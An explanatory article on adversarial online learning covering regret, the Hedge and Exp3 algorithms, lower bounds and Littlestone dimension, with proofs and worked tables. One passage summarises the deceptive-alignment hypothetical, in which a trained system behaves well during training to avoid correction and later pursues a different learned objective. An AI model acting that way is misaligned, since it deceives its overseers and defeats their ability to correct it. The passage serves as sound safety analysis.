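# Regret guarantees in adversarial online learning and where they place the adversary

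## The online learning game and what regret measures

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory that studies algorithms that make a series of decisions, using the result of each to improve the next. The name comes from online algorithms, which have to act before they have seen all of their input, and is unrelated to the internet. Typical applications include spam filtering, ad selection for search engines and routing traffic through a network. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) models all three as the same mathematical problem.

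Theorems in adversarial online learning hold for every sequence of data, including one that an opponent has chosen to make the algorithm fail. Statistical theory, by contrast, usually assumes that observations come from a fixed probability distribution, so that past data are representative of future data. Guarantees for every sequence are possible because they concern regret, a relative measure of how much worse the algorithm did than the best single decision it could have stuck to throughout. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, traces the idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1951 compared each action with the best one available in the same circumstances. In 1957 James Hannan applied the idea to repeated games and designed an algorithm whose average regret approaches zero over time.

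### One round of the game

The game has two parties. The learner is an algorithm. The environment is whatever determines how good or bad each decision turns out to be, whether that is a stock market, the senders of spam or a human opponent. They play $T$ rounds, and round $t$ runs as follows:

1. The learner commits to a decision $x_t$ from a decision set that both sides know.
2. The environment reveals a loss function $\ell_t$, which gives every possible decision a number, here between 0 and 1. Higher is worse. The learner incurs $\ell_t(x_t)$.
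3. The learner applies its update rule, the fixed procedure that turns the losses so far into the next decision.

Orabona's opening example is a guessing game. In each round, the environment picks a number $y_t$ between 0 and 1, the learner guesses $x_t$, and the loss is the squared difference $(x_t - y_t)^2$. The numbers need not be related from round to round, and the environment may pick its number after seeing the guess.

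In this version, called full information, the learner finds out the loss that every decision would have incurred. Many applications provide less feedback. For example, a spam filter that gets user reports only on the emails it let through never finds out whether the ones it blocked were spam.

The literature calls the environment an adversary because a proof that covers every sequence must cover the most hostile one. *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) notes that the adversary need not be malicious and might draw its losses from a distribution. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, recommend the same methods for data that are not hostile but come from processes too difficult to model.

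### Why regret and not total loss

No algorithm can guarantee a small total loss, because the adversary can assign a loss of 1 to every decision in every round, so the total over $T$ rounds is $T$ whatever the learner does. Requiring the adversary to leave a good decision available in each round does not help much. If the learner is deterministic, an adversary who knows the update rule can compute the next decision, assign it a loss of 1, and assign every other decision a loss of 0, which again gives a total of $T$.

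Regret subtracts the part of the loss that hindsight could not have avoided. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the comparator class, the set of fixed decisions against which the learner is judged. After $T$ rounds,

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(x_t) \; - \; \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(u).$$

The first sum is what the learner lost. The second is what the best member of the class would have lost on the same rounds. A learner is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds on every sequence the environment is allowed to produce, so that

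$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{\mathrm{Regret}_T}{T} \le 0.$$

The name "no-regret" is slightly too strong, because total regret may keep growing forever as long as the average per round tends to zero or below. The average can be negative because a learner that changes its decisions can beat every fixed one.

If every decision has loss 1 in each of the $T$ rounds, the learner and the best fixed decision both lose $T$, so regret is zero. Any loss that every comparator would also have incurred cancels out of the regret.

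Keeping the comparator fixed matters. Suppose there are two options, and in each round a fair coin determines which has loss 1 and which has loss 0. Any learner's total loss will be about $T/2$. Someone who could pick the better option in every round with hindsight would have zero loss, and no algorithm could close that gap. But the best single option also has a total loss close to $T/2$, since the coin favors each option about equally often, so the learner has done nearly as well as possible against that benchmark.

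The guessing game shows how a bound can hold against an opponent who sees each guess before choosing a number. The best fixed guess in hindsight is the average of all the numbers. The learner cannot know that in advance, so it guesses the average of the numbers so far. A player who could include the current round's number in that average before guessing would do at least as well as the best fixed guess, and the real learner is only one round behind. In round $t$ a new number can move the average by at most $1/t$, so being one round behind adds less and less loss as the game goes on. Summing this extra loss over all rounds, Orabona obtains a regret of at most $4 + 4\ln T$. After a million rounds that is about 59, or less than 0.0001 per round. The proof relies only on the best fixed guess changing slowly, which no opponent can prevent, so it does not depend on the future resembling the past.

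When the learner has a finite list of options, it cannot choose an average of them and must randomize instead. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) proves that every deterministic algorithm fails in this case. In each round, the environment assigns a loss of 1 to the option the algorithm is about to choose and 0 to the others. Over $T$ rounds the algorithm loses $T$, but it chose at least one of the options in no more than half of the rounds, so that option lost at most $T/2$. Regret is therefore at least half a unit per round, however large $T$ is. A learner that chooses at random can avoid this, provided that the losses can depend on its probabilities but not on the outcome of the current draw.

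Hazan explains that the game is hopeless for the learner without two further restrictions. First, losses must be bounded. Otherwise the environment could impose an enormous loss in the first round and scale down the losses in every later round, so the learner could never make up for its first mistake. Second, the decision set must be bounded or have some structure. With infinitely many unrelated options, the environment could keep penalizing each one the learner tries while keeping the loss of some untried option at zero.

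Low regret is not the same as low loss. Kasy (2025), in *Adversarial online learning*, sums up the guarantee as doing well "if anyone can do well", where "anyone" means a member of the comparator class. He then asks whether a regret bound should console Bertrand Russell's chicken, which the farmer feeds every day until he wrings its neck. It probably should not, if every comparator would also have died. A designer can set a more demanding benchmark by enlarging the class, but the bound is then weaker for the same number of rounds.

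### The batch guarantee

Most machine learning systems come with a different sort of promise, when they come with one at all. In the batch setting the learner receives $T$ training examples in one go, all drawn independently from a single unknown distribution. It produces one predictor, and theory judges that predictor by its expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution. The counterpart of regret is excess risk, the gap between this expected loss and the smallest expected loss in a class $\mathcal{F}$ of predictors. For a finite class and losses between 0 and 1, Foster and Rakhlin show that the predictor with the best fit to the training data has, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an excess risk of at most

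$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{T}}.$$

With a thousand predictors, ten thousand examples and $\delta = 0.05$, that comes to about 0.046.

Even without assuming that the data come from a distribution, the best online algorithms achieve an average regret of the same order, $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{F}|/T}$, on every sequence. *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality* (2009) partly explains this similarity. For online convex optimization, where the losses are convex functions, it expresses the optimal regret as a statistical quantity evaluated on the worst random process an adversary could choose to generate the data.

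An online guarantee also implies a batch one. The batch predictor is the average of the $T$ predictors that an online learner uses as it goes through the training set. Each of these is chosen before its example arrives, so its loss on that example is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss on new data. The regret benchmark is at least as hard to match as the predictor with the lowest expected loss, because a comparator picked after the fact fits the actual data at least as well as that predictor does. Foster and Rakhlin conclude that, if the loss is convex, the averaged predictor's expected excess risk is at most the expected regret divided by $T$.

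A strong guarantee on independent draws does not imply one on adversarial sequences. Suppose one predictor always answers 0, another always answers 1, and a learner follows whichever has made fewer mistakes so far, choosing 0 when they are tied. This rule has a strong guarantee on independent draws, but on the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, it is wrong every time, while each constant predictor is wrong half the time.

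The assumption about the distribution is the batch guarantee's main weakness once a system is released. Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control* calls the guarantee "more or less impossible to use rigorously in a realistic scenario", because data collected after training will normally follow a different distribution from the training data. That seems right about proofs, though many systems work tolerably well under modest shifts that no theorem covers. The online guarantee requires losses to keep arriving and the learner to keep updating, so it doesn't cover how a system behaves after release if it stops learning then.

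### Who controls what

The proofs depend on a division of control. The designer is the person or organization that builds the learner.

| Part of the game | Designer, through the learner | Environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Update rule | Picks it; the learner follows it in every round | May know it in full |
| Decision set and comparator class | Picks both before the first round | Knows both, cannot change them |
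| Random draws | The learner makes them | Knows the probabilities but not the current outcome |
| Losses | Assumes a family, such as losses between 0 and 1 | Picks any member of the family in each round |
| What the loss stands for | Treats it as the thing that matters | Has no say |

Both players know most of this. In *No-Regret Learnability for Piecewise Linear Losses* (2014), for instance, they know the loss function and the sets of available moves before they start. The players differ in what the analysis assumes about their behavior. Orabona considers it reasonable to restrict the family of losses, since designers usually have some say over it, and unreasonable to assume anything about the future, over which they have almost none. The environment may therefore choose whichever losses in the family are worst for the learner. The learner must follow its update rule exactly, because the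 regret proof relies on each step of that rule.

The last row is easy to overlook. The regret formula contains a single loss and no separate term for the designer's actual goal. If the loss doesn't match that goal, the theorem still holds, but the learner may serve the designer badly.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend, worry about a different kind of worst case. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the objective used to select a system in training from the objective the system itself uses to select its actions. The second is a learned objective, which may differ from the loss the system was trained on. In the paper's example, an agent earns a reward for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach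 something red" score the same in training, and only a test in a maze with blue doors would distinguish them. The worst case is a system that has such a mismatched objective and also models its own training. Suppose it runs five times and only the first two runs are training. Training rewards corner A of a grid, but the system's learned objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Going to B at once would lead to a correction and yield one visit, while going to A twice and then to B would yield three. The system therefore serves its unintended objective best by behaving perfectly in training. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. They presented it as a hypothetical with demanding conditions. The objective must extend across updates to the system, and the system must both model the selection it is under and expect the threat of modification to end.

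The training process fits the table well enough, since the designer picked the update rule and the data supply the losses. The trained system is harder to assign to a column. It makes the decisions, as the learner does, but the designer did not pick its objective, and its actions no longer depend on the training loss once training is over. It can also do well for as long as that suits its objective and then do badly when it chooses, which only the environment can do in the table.

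## Prediction with expert advice

In prediction with expert advice, the learner has a finite list of $N$ options, called experts, and sees every expert's loss after each round. An obvious strategy is to follow the leader, the expert with the smallest total loss so far. A version that always broke ties in favor of 0 failed on the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0. In *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) give a sequence of losses for two experts on which the strategy fails however it breaks ties. The first expert loses 0.5 in round 1 and the second loses nothing. After that, the losses alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0).

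| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of expert 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Loss of expert 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leader before the round | tie | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss from following the leader | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The experts are tied in round 1, so the learner weights them equally. After that, one expert always has a lower cumulative loss than the other, and that expert incurs the loss in the next round. Following the leader therefore loses about $T$ over $T$ rounds, while each expert loses only about $T/2$. After 1,000 rounds the regret is about 500.

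The strategy does well on many other sequences. De Rooij and colleagues prove that its regret is at most the number of times one expert overtakes another. If the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution and one expert is better on average, the lead almost surely changes only finitely often. Even a small change to the bad sequence can keep the regret low. If expert 1 loses 1 in each of the first two rounds and the losses then alternate as before, expert 2 leads throughout and the regret stays at 0.5 forever.

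The learner does poorly on the bad sequence because a lead of half a point moves all its weight from one expert to the other. Every deterministic rule that picks a single expert has a bad sequence, so the learner has to spread its weight over the experts and shift it gradually.

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, describe this as the problem of a gambler who keeps losing at the races and lets his friends bet for him. He divides a fixed sum among them before each race according to how well they have done, and hopes to finish the season nearly as well off as if he had given everything to the luckiest one. If expert $i$ gets a share $p_{t,i}$ of the weight in round $t$ and loses $\ell_{t,i}$, the learner loses the weighted average

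$$h_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{t,i}\,\ell_{t,i}.$$

When the learner cannot divide its decision among the experts, it picks one at random with these probabilities, and $h_t$ is its expected loss. If the experts make numerical predictions and the loss is convex, the learner can instead predict the weighted average of their predictions, whose loss is at most $h_t$.

### The Hedge algorithm

Freund and Schapire's algorithm, Hedge, gives every expert an initial weight of 1. After each round, it multiplies each expert's weight by a factor that depends on that expert's loss:

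$$w_{t+1,i} = w_{t,i}\,e^{-\eta \ell_{t,i}}, \qquad p_{t,i} = \frac{w_{t,i}}{\sum_{j} w_{t,j}}.$$

The number $\eta > 0$ is the learning rate. At $\eta = 0.5$, an expert that loses 1 keeps about 61% of its weight, and an expert that loses nothing keeps all of it. Hedge behaves more like following the leader as $\eta$ grows, while an $\eta$ near zero keeps the shares close to equal whatever the losses.

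Hedge extends weighted majority, an older algorithm that Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth had used to predict sequences of yes-or-no outcomes. Freund and Schapire showed that the same multiplicative rule works for any bounded loss. The rule is a special case of mirror descent, a general method for convex losses, and it includes Bayesian updating as a special case. De Rooij and colleagues note that if $\eta = 1$ and each expert's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the shares are the experts' posterior probabilities.

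### Proof of the regret bound

The proof tracks $W_t$, the sum of all the weights after $t$ rounds, which starts at $W_0 = N$. Let $H_T$ be the learner's total loss and $L^*_T$ the total loss of the best expert.

The sum cannot fall below the weight of the best expert, because every weight is positive:

$$W_T \ge e^{-\eta L^*_T}.$$

The learner's own losses determine how fast the sum falls. Dividing the sum after round $t$ by the sum before it gives

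$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} = \sum_{i} p_{t,i}\, e^{-\eta \ell_{t,i}}.$$

If all experts had the same loss in that round, the right-hand side would be exactly $e^{-\eta h_t}$. When their losses differ it is somewhat larger, because the exponential function is convex. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random variables, limits the excess. For losses between 0 and 1,

$$\sum_{i} p_{t,i}\, e^{-\eta \ell_{t,i}} \le e^{-\eta h_t + \eta^2/8}.$$

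(The 8 comes from the fact that a quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, which the lemma then halves.) Multiplying these inequalities over all $T$ rounds yields

$$W_T \le N e^{-\eta H_T + \eta^2 T/8}.$$

The lower bound on $W_T$ cannot exceed the upper bound. Taking logarithms of both, dividing by $\eta$ and rearranging, we get

$$H_T - L^*_T \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

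Heavy losses for the learner shrink the total weight, but the total can never be smaller than the best expert's remaining weight. So the learner can lose a lot only if every expert has also lost a lot.

The first term is large when $\eta$ is small, since Hedge then takes a long time to move its weight to good experts. The second is large when $\eta$ is large, because Hedge then overreacts to individual rounds. The two are equal at $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, which minimizes their sum:

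$$\mathrm{Regret}_T \le \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, first proves a version that is looser by a factor of two, using only elementary inequalities, and leaves the sharper one as an exercise. This choice of $\eta$ requires knowing $T$ in advance, and Seldin gives two ways to avoid that. One is to restart Hedge with a smaller $\eta$ each time the number of rounds doubles, which keeps regret below about $2.4\sqrt{T\ln N}$. A better one is to decrease $\eta$ every round, setting $\eta_t = 2\sqrt{\ln N/t}$, which gives a bound of $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for every $T$.

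### Three rounds by hand, and larger cases

Suppose there are two experts, $\eta = 0.5$, and the losses are (0, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0).

| Round | Weights before the round | Shares | Losses | Learner's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0, 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1, 0.607 | 0.622, 0.378 | 0, 1 | 0.378 |
| 3 | 1, 0.368 | 0.731, 0.269 | 1, 0 | 0.731 |

The learner loses 1.61 in total and the best expert loses 1, so the regret is 0.61. The regret bound is $\ln 2/0.5 + 0.5 \times 3/8$, or 1.57. After round 3 the weights are 0.607 and 0.368, which sum to 0.974. The proof bounds this sum between 0.607, the first expert's weight alone, and 0.983. The sum is close to the upper limit, so nearly all of the gap between the regret and its bound comes from ignoring the second expert's weight in the lower limit.

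For 1,000 rounds and two experts, the learning rate that minimizes the bound is about 0.0745, which gives a bound of about 19. At that rate, on the sequence on which following the leader fails, Hedge loses about 10 more than the better expert, compared with 500 more for following the leader. A smaller rate would do better on this sequence, and de Rooij and colleagues found that the regret becomes negligible at rates below about 0.01.

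The number of experts has little effect on the regret bound because it enters only through its logarithm. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 107 with ten experts and about 322 with a billion, or 0.01 and 0.03 per round. However, Hedge as written updates every weight in every round, so a billion experts require a hundred million times as much computation as ten.

The bound is also loose when some expert is very good. Freund and Schapire show that a designer who knows in advance that the best expert will lose at most $\tilde L$ can choose the learning rate so that regret is at most $\sqrt{2\tilde L\ln N} + \ln N$. With a thousand experts, the best of which loses at most 10, regret is below 19 however long the game lasts, whereas the general bound for 10,000 rounds is 186.

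### Experts as black boxes

The proof uses only the experts' losses and the fact that these lie between 0 and 1. Seldin points out that when the learner follows one expert at a time, its strategy depends on the losses and not on the content of the advice. An expert may be a doctor, a constant answer, a neural network or a program that the adversary wrote. The experts may collude, and they may have any motive or none. Hedge treats two experts with the same record identically, even if one reasoned well and the other was lucky.

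The regret bound covers every sequence of losses, so the theorem applies widely, but this also limits its uses. A large weight reflects a record of low losses and is no evidence about what the expert will do next. An expert can therefore gain a large weight and then start to incur high losses, and the bound would still hold.

If the designer has reasons to prefer some experts, the initial weights can reflect them. Freund and Schapire allow any starting distribution and replace $\ln N$ in the comparison with expert $i$ by $\ln(1/w_i)$, where $w_i$ is that expert's initial share of the weight. With a billion experts, giving one expert half of the initial weight reduces this number from 20.7 to 0.7 for that expert, while the other term, $\eta T/8$, stays the same.

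Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, give a stronger guarantee for a single designated baseline, such as a standard medical protocol. Their algorithm keeps its regret against the baseline to order $(\ln T)^2$, while its regret against the best expert exceeds the usual $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ by only logarithmic factors. When the environment reacts to the learner's past choices, they also have to assume a limit on how strongly it reacts. Someone has to choose the baseline beforehand, and the algorithm does not test whether it is a good choice.

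### Why no algorithm can do much better

Suppose the adversary sets every loss by flipping a separate fair coin for each expert in each round. Any learner then has an expected total loss of $T/2$, as does each individual expert. But regret compares the learner with the expert that turned out best, and the best of $N$ experts will usually have a total loss below $T/2$ by luck.

How lucky is easy to estimate. An expert's total loss has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{T}/2$. The smallest of $N$ such totals is typically about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations below the mean, so the expected regret is roughly

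$$\sqrt{2\ln N}\times\frac{\sqrt{T}}{2} = \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}},$$

which is exactly Hedge's upper bound. Seldin states the result as a limit in which both $N$ and $T$ go to infinity, and calls such a close match between upper and lower bounds extremely rare. The match is looser for small $N$. With two experts and 10,000 rounds, coin flips produce an expected regret of about 28, and the upper bound is 59.

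The adversary in this argument does not use the learner's update rule or respond to its choices, and could fix all of the losses before the game begins. The game is hard because no expert is really better than any other, so the learner has nothing to learn, yet one expert will still look best in hindsight.

When losses are random and one expert's average loss is lower than every other expert's by at least $\Delta$, the best achievable regret is of order $\ln N/\Delta$, as Hu and colleagues note, and does not grow with $T$. For ten experts and a gap of 0.1, $\ln N/\Delta$ is about 23. De Rooij and colleagues found that versions of Hedge tuned for the worst case typically still have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ on easy data. Their algorithm, FlipFlop, alternates between following the leader and a self-tuning version of Hedge. Its regret is at most 5.64 times that of following the leader, plus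 a small constant, and it also has a worst-case bound of order $\sqrt{T}$.

### Infinitely many experts

The bound $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$ gives no guarantee when $N$ is infinite. Classes of prediction rules in machine learning are usually infinite, because most rules have real-valued parameters. Whether a learner can achieve sublinear regret against an infinite class depends on the structure of the class.

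In classification, the learner sees an input $x_t$ each round, predicts a label of 0 or 1, then finds out the true label and loses 1 if it was wrong. The experts are functions from inputs to labels. One of the simplest infinite classes consists of thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1. The function with threshold $a$ gives the label 1 to every $x \le a$ and 0 to every $x > a$.

Thresholds are easy to learn from random data. If the labels follow a threshold, the learner can put its cut anywhere between the largest input labeled 1 and the smallest input labeled 0. As examples accumulate, new inputs rarely fall into the remaining gap. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how hard a class is to learn in this setting. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single input either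 label but can never label the larger of two inputs 1 and the smaller 0. Any class of finite VC dimension is learnable from independent draws.

An adversary who picks the inputs can make any learner on the same class err in every round. It starts with $x_1 = 0.5$ and declares whatever the learner predicted to be wrong. If the learner predicts 1, the true label is 0 and the threshold must lie below 0.5. The adversary then asks about 0.25. If the learner predicts 0, the true label is 1, and the threshold lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The adversary next asks about the midpoint, 0.375, and so on. The interval of thresholds that fit all the labels halves in each round but never becomes empty, so some threshold makes no mistakes.

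Randomizing does not give the learner sublinear regret here. The adversary can pick each label with a fair coin and choose the next input from whichever half remains. Any learner then makes $T/2$ mistakes in expectation and has an expected regret of $T/2$. The adversary doesn't need to observe the learner, since it could flip all the coins beforehand.

The Littlestone dimension, named after Nick Littlestone, measures how many mistakes an adversary can force on a learner. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) defines it using binary trees. Each node holds an input, and its two branches correspond to the labels 0 and 1. A class of functions shatters a tree of depth $d$ if, for each of the $2^d$ paths from top to bottom, some function in the class gives every input on the path the label of the branch the path takes. The Littlestone dimension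 is the depth of the deepest tree the class shatters. On a shattered tree of depth $d$, an adversary can force $d$ mistakes on a deterministic learner while one function in the class makes none.

The VC dimension uses a fixed set of inputs, whereas the Littlestone dimension uses a tree in which the next input may depend on the labels so far. The adversary above chose its inputs this way, and the same freedom gives thresholds an infinite Littlestone dimension. Against an unrestricted adversary, a class is learnable exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite, a result that Blanchard and Kpotufe credit to Littlestone's 1988 work and a 2009 paper by Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz. For example, the class of all functions that give the label 1 to at most $k$ inputs is infinite but has Littlestone dimension $k$, so it is learnable.

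Every finite class has finite Littlestone dimension, including thresholds on any computer that rounds its inputs, although Blanchard and Kpotufe call classes of finite Littlestone dimension "somewhat contrived". With inputs rounded to three decimal places, there are only 1,001 distinguishable thresholds, and Hedge's regret bound for 10,000 rounds is 186. With 32 bits of precision, it is about 333. The impossibility result for a single threshold thus depends on unlimited precision. Rounding helps less with many parameters. At 32 bits each, the bound falls below the trivial value of $T$ only after about 11 rounds per parameter, and running Hedge over all combinations would be infeasible.

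### Adversaries with limited choice of data

The adversary's strategy against thresholds also fails if the learner knows all the inputs in advance and the adversary chooses only the labels. *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) calls this setting fixed design. Sauer's lemma implies that thresholds can label $T$ given inputs in at most $T+1$ ways, so the learner can treat each labeling as one expert and run Hedge. For 10,000 inputs, this gives a regret of at most 215, even though the class of thresholds is infinite.

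Most real problems lie somewhere between fixed design, where the list of inputs is known, and the fully adversarial game, where an opponent can choose any input. Wu and colleagues therefore study regret when the inputs come from an unknown random process within a limited family and the labels are still the worst possible. By changing the family, they recover both settings as special cases.

In Blanchard and Kpotufe's model, the adversary selects a probability distribution from a permitted set $\mathcal{D}$ in each round, together with a rule for labeling inputs, and the environment draws the input from that distribution. The game is fully adversarial if $\mathcal{D}$ contains every distribution, and the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution if $\mathcal{D}$ contains only one. They ask which combinations of $\mathcal{D}$ and a function class allow average regret to approach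 zero.

Earlier work on smoothed adversaries had answered this question for an important case, where no permitted distribution can concentrate too heavily on a small region. Suppose that no distribution may have more than ten times the density of the uniform distribution. After ten rounds of halving, the thresholds that fit the labels occupy an interval about 0.001 wide. The adversary needs an input inside this interval to continue, but the density limit gives it at most about a 1% chance of getting one each round.

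Blanchard and Kpotufe's general condition builds on the same idea. The adversary can exploit a disagreement between two functions only if some permitted distribution makes the region of inputs where they disagree reasonably likely. For each $\varepsilon > 0$, they consider binary trees built from disagreement regions that have probability at least $\varepsilon$ under some permitted distribution. Against an oblivious adversary, which fixes all of its choices before the game, a class of finite VC dimension is learnable exactly when these trees have bounded depth for each $\varepsilon$.

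The condition for learning is stricter against an adaptive adversary, which reacts to what the learner has done. It depends on the parts of the regions of disagreement from which the adversary can force further rounds in which the learner incurs loss. Learning is possible only if the number of such rounds the adversary can force is limited. Blanchard and Kpotufe give examples of classes with a VC dimension of 1 that are learnable against oblivious adversaries but not against adaptive ones.

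For linear classifiers, which separate inputs with a flat boundary, the two conditions coincide. A set of distributions is learnable for these classifiers exactly when thresholds are learnable along every one-dimensional projection of the data. A single algorithm also achieves vanishing average regret for every learnable set $\mathcal{D}$ without knowing which set the adversary uses. Whether such an algorithm exists for general function classes is an open question. Blanchard and Kpotufe mainly studied when learning is possible, and their general procedures are not computationally efficient.

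## Adversarial bandits and environments that react

Hedge needs to know every expert's loss after each round. A learner that sees only the loss of the decision it took has bandit feedback, named after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler picks one of $K$ slot machines ("one-armed bandits") in each round and sees only that machine's payoff. In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) give the example of a sender who repeatedly picks a route through a communication network and learns the transmission cost of that route alone. The classical theory assumed that each machine's payoffs come from a fixed distribution. Network costs may not, so Auer and colleagues let an adversary set them.

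### Estimating losses the learner did not see

Their algorithm, Exp3 (for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation"), amounts to running Hedge on estimated losses. In round $t$ it draws one option $I_t$ from its current probabilities $p_{t,i}$ and observes the loss of that option. It then gives every option an estimated loss,

$$\hat\ell_{t,i} = \begin{cases} \ell_{t,i}/p_{t,i} & \text{if } i = I_t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

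and multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta\hat\ell_{t,i}}$.

Dividing by the probability makes up for how rarely the learner sees an option. If an option has a 10% chance of being chosen, its loss comes to light in one round out of ten on average, so each observation counts ten times. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over the possible draws equals the true loss:

$$p_{t,i}\cdot\frac{\ell_{t,i}}{p_{t,i}} + (1-p_{t,i})\cdot 0 = \ell_{t,i}.$$

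Here is one round with three options.

| Option | Probability | True loss | Estimate if chosen | Estimate if not chosen | Average estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.00 | 0 | 0.9 |

The estimates are right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. The estimate for option 3 is 9 in a tenth of cases and 0 in the rest, although no true loss exceeds 1.

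### How the variance enters the proof

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), prove a regret bound for this form of Exp3. With a constant learning rate, the argument is nearly the one for Hedge. It again tracks the sum of the weights, $W_t$, which starts at $K$. Hoeffding's lemma no longer helps, because it needs losses in a small known range and the estimates can be as large as $1/p_{t,i}$. The inequality $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$, which holds for every $x \ge 0$, takes its place:

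$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}} = \sum_i p_{t,i}\,e^{-\eta\hat\ell_{t,i}} \le 1 - \eta\sum_i p_{t,i}\hat\ell_{t,i} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\sum_i p_{t,i}\hat\ell_{t,i}^2.$$

Only the chosen option has a nonzero estimate, so $\sum_i p_{t,i}\hat\ell_{t,i}$ is exactly the loss that the learner incurred. The sum of squares measures how noisy the estimates are. Taking logarithms, adding up the rounds and using the fact that $W_T$ is at least the final weight of any single option $k$, we get

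$$\sum_{t}\ell_{t,I_t} - \sum_{t}\hat\ell_{t,k} \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{t}\sum_{i} p_{t,i}\hat\ell_{t,i}^2.$$

The last step is to average over the learner's random draws. Because the estimates are unbiased, the estimated total loss of option $k$ becomes its true total loss. In the sum of squares, option $i$ contributes $p_{t,i}(\ell_{t,i}/p_{t,i})^2 = \ell_{t,i}^2/p_{t,i}$ if the learner chooses it, which happens with probability $p_{t,i}$. Its average contribution is therefore $\ell_{t,i}^2$, which is at most 1. Rarely chosen options have very noisy estimates, but their small probabilities offset the noise. All $K$ options together contribute at most $K$ per round. (In the table they contribute 1.10, and the limit is 3.) Expected regret is therefore at most $\ln K/\eta + \eta KT/2$, and the best learning rate, $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln K/(TK)}$, gives

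$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Regret}_T] \le \sqrt{2TK\ln K}.$$

For ten options and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 679, against 107 with full information. The ratio of the two bounds is $2\sqrt{K}$. The factor $\sqrt{K}$ comes from the noise in the estimates, and the factor 2 comes from using a cruder inequality than Hoeffding's lemma. Auer and colleagues worked with rewards instead of losses, and their original bound has a larger constant, $2.63\sqrt{TK\ln K}$, or about 1,262 in this example.

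These bounds hold on average over the learner's draws, and regret in a single run can be much higher. Auer and colleagues warn that the variance is large enough for Exp3's regret to reach order $T^{3/4}$. They therefore designed a variant, Exp3.P, that adds a bonus to each option's estimated reward, with larger bonuses for options it rarely chooses. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that this variant's regret stays below $5.15\sqrt{TK\ln(K/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. At $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is about 3,750 in the same example, more than five times the bound on Exp3's average regret.

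### Why the learner has to explore

A learner with bandit feedback has to keep trying options that look bad. The original Exp3 mixes a small uniform probability into its choices because otherwise, as Auer and colleagues explain, it might drop an option after a few low rewards and never see the high rewards that came later. The version with losses explores without mixing, because choosing an option can only lower its weight. Whenever the most likely option incurs a loss, the probabilities of the others rise.

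Exploration has a price that no algorithm can avoid. Auer and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is an assignment of rewards on which its expected regret is at least

$$\frac{1}{20}\min\{\sqrt{KT},\,T\}.$$

To see where $\sqrt{KT}$ comes from, suppose every option pays out like a fair coin except one, whose chance of paying is higher by $\sqrt{K/T}$. With ten options and 10,000 rounds, that advantage is about 0.032. The learner can try each option 1,000 times on average, which gives an estimate of its payout rate with a standard error of about 0.016. That is too imprecise to identify the better option reliably among ten, and a learner that never chose it would have a regret of about 316. The rigorous argument proves a lower bound of only a twentieth of this. The remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds was a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln K}$. *Optimal Bandits with Switching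 Costs* (Gan, 2026) credits Audibert and Bubeck with an algorithm that removed this gap in 2009, so the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

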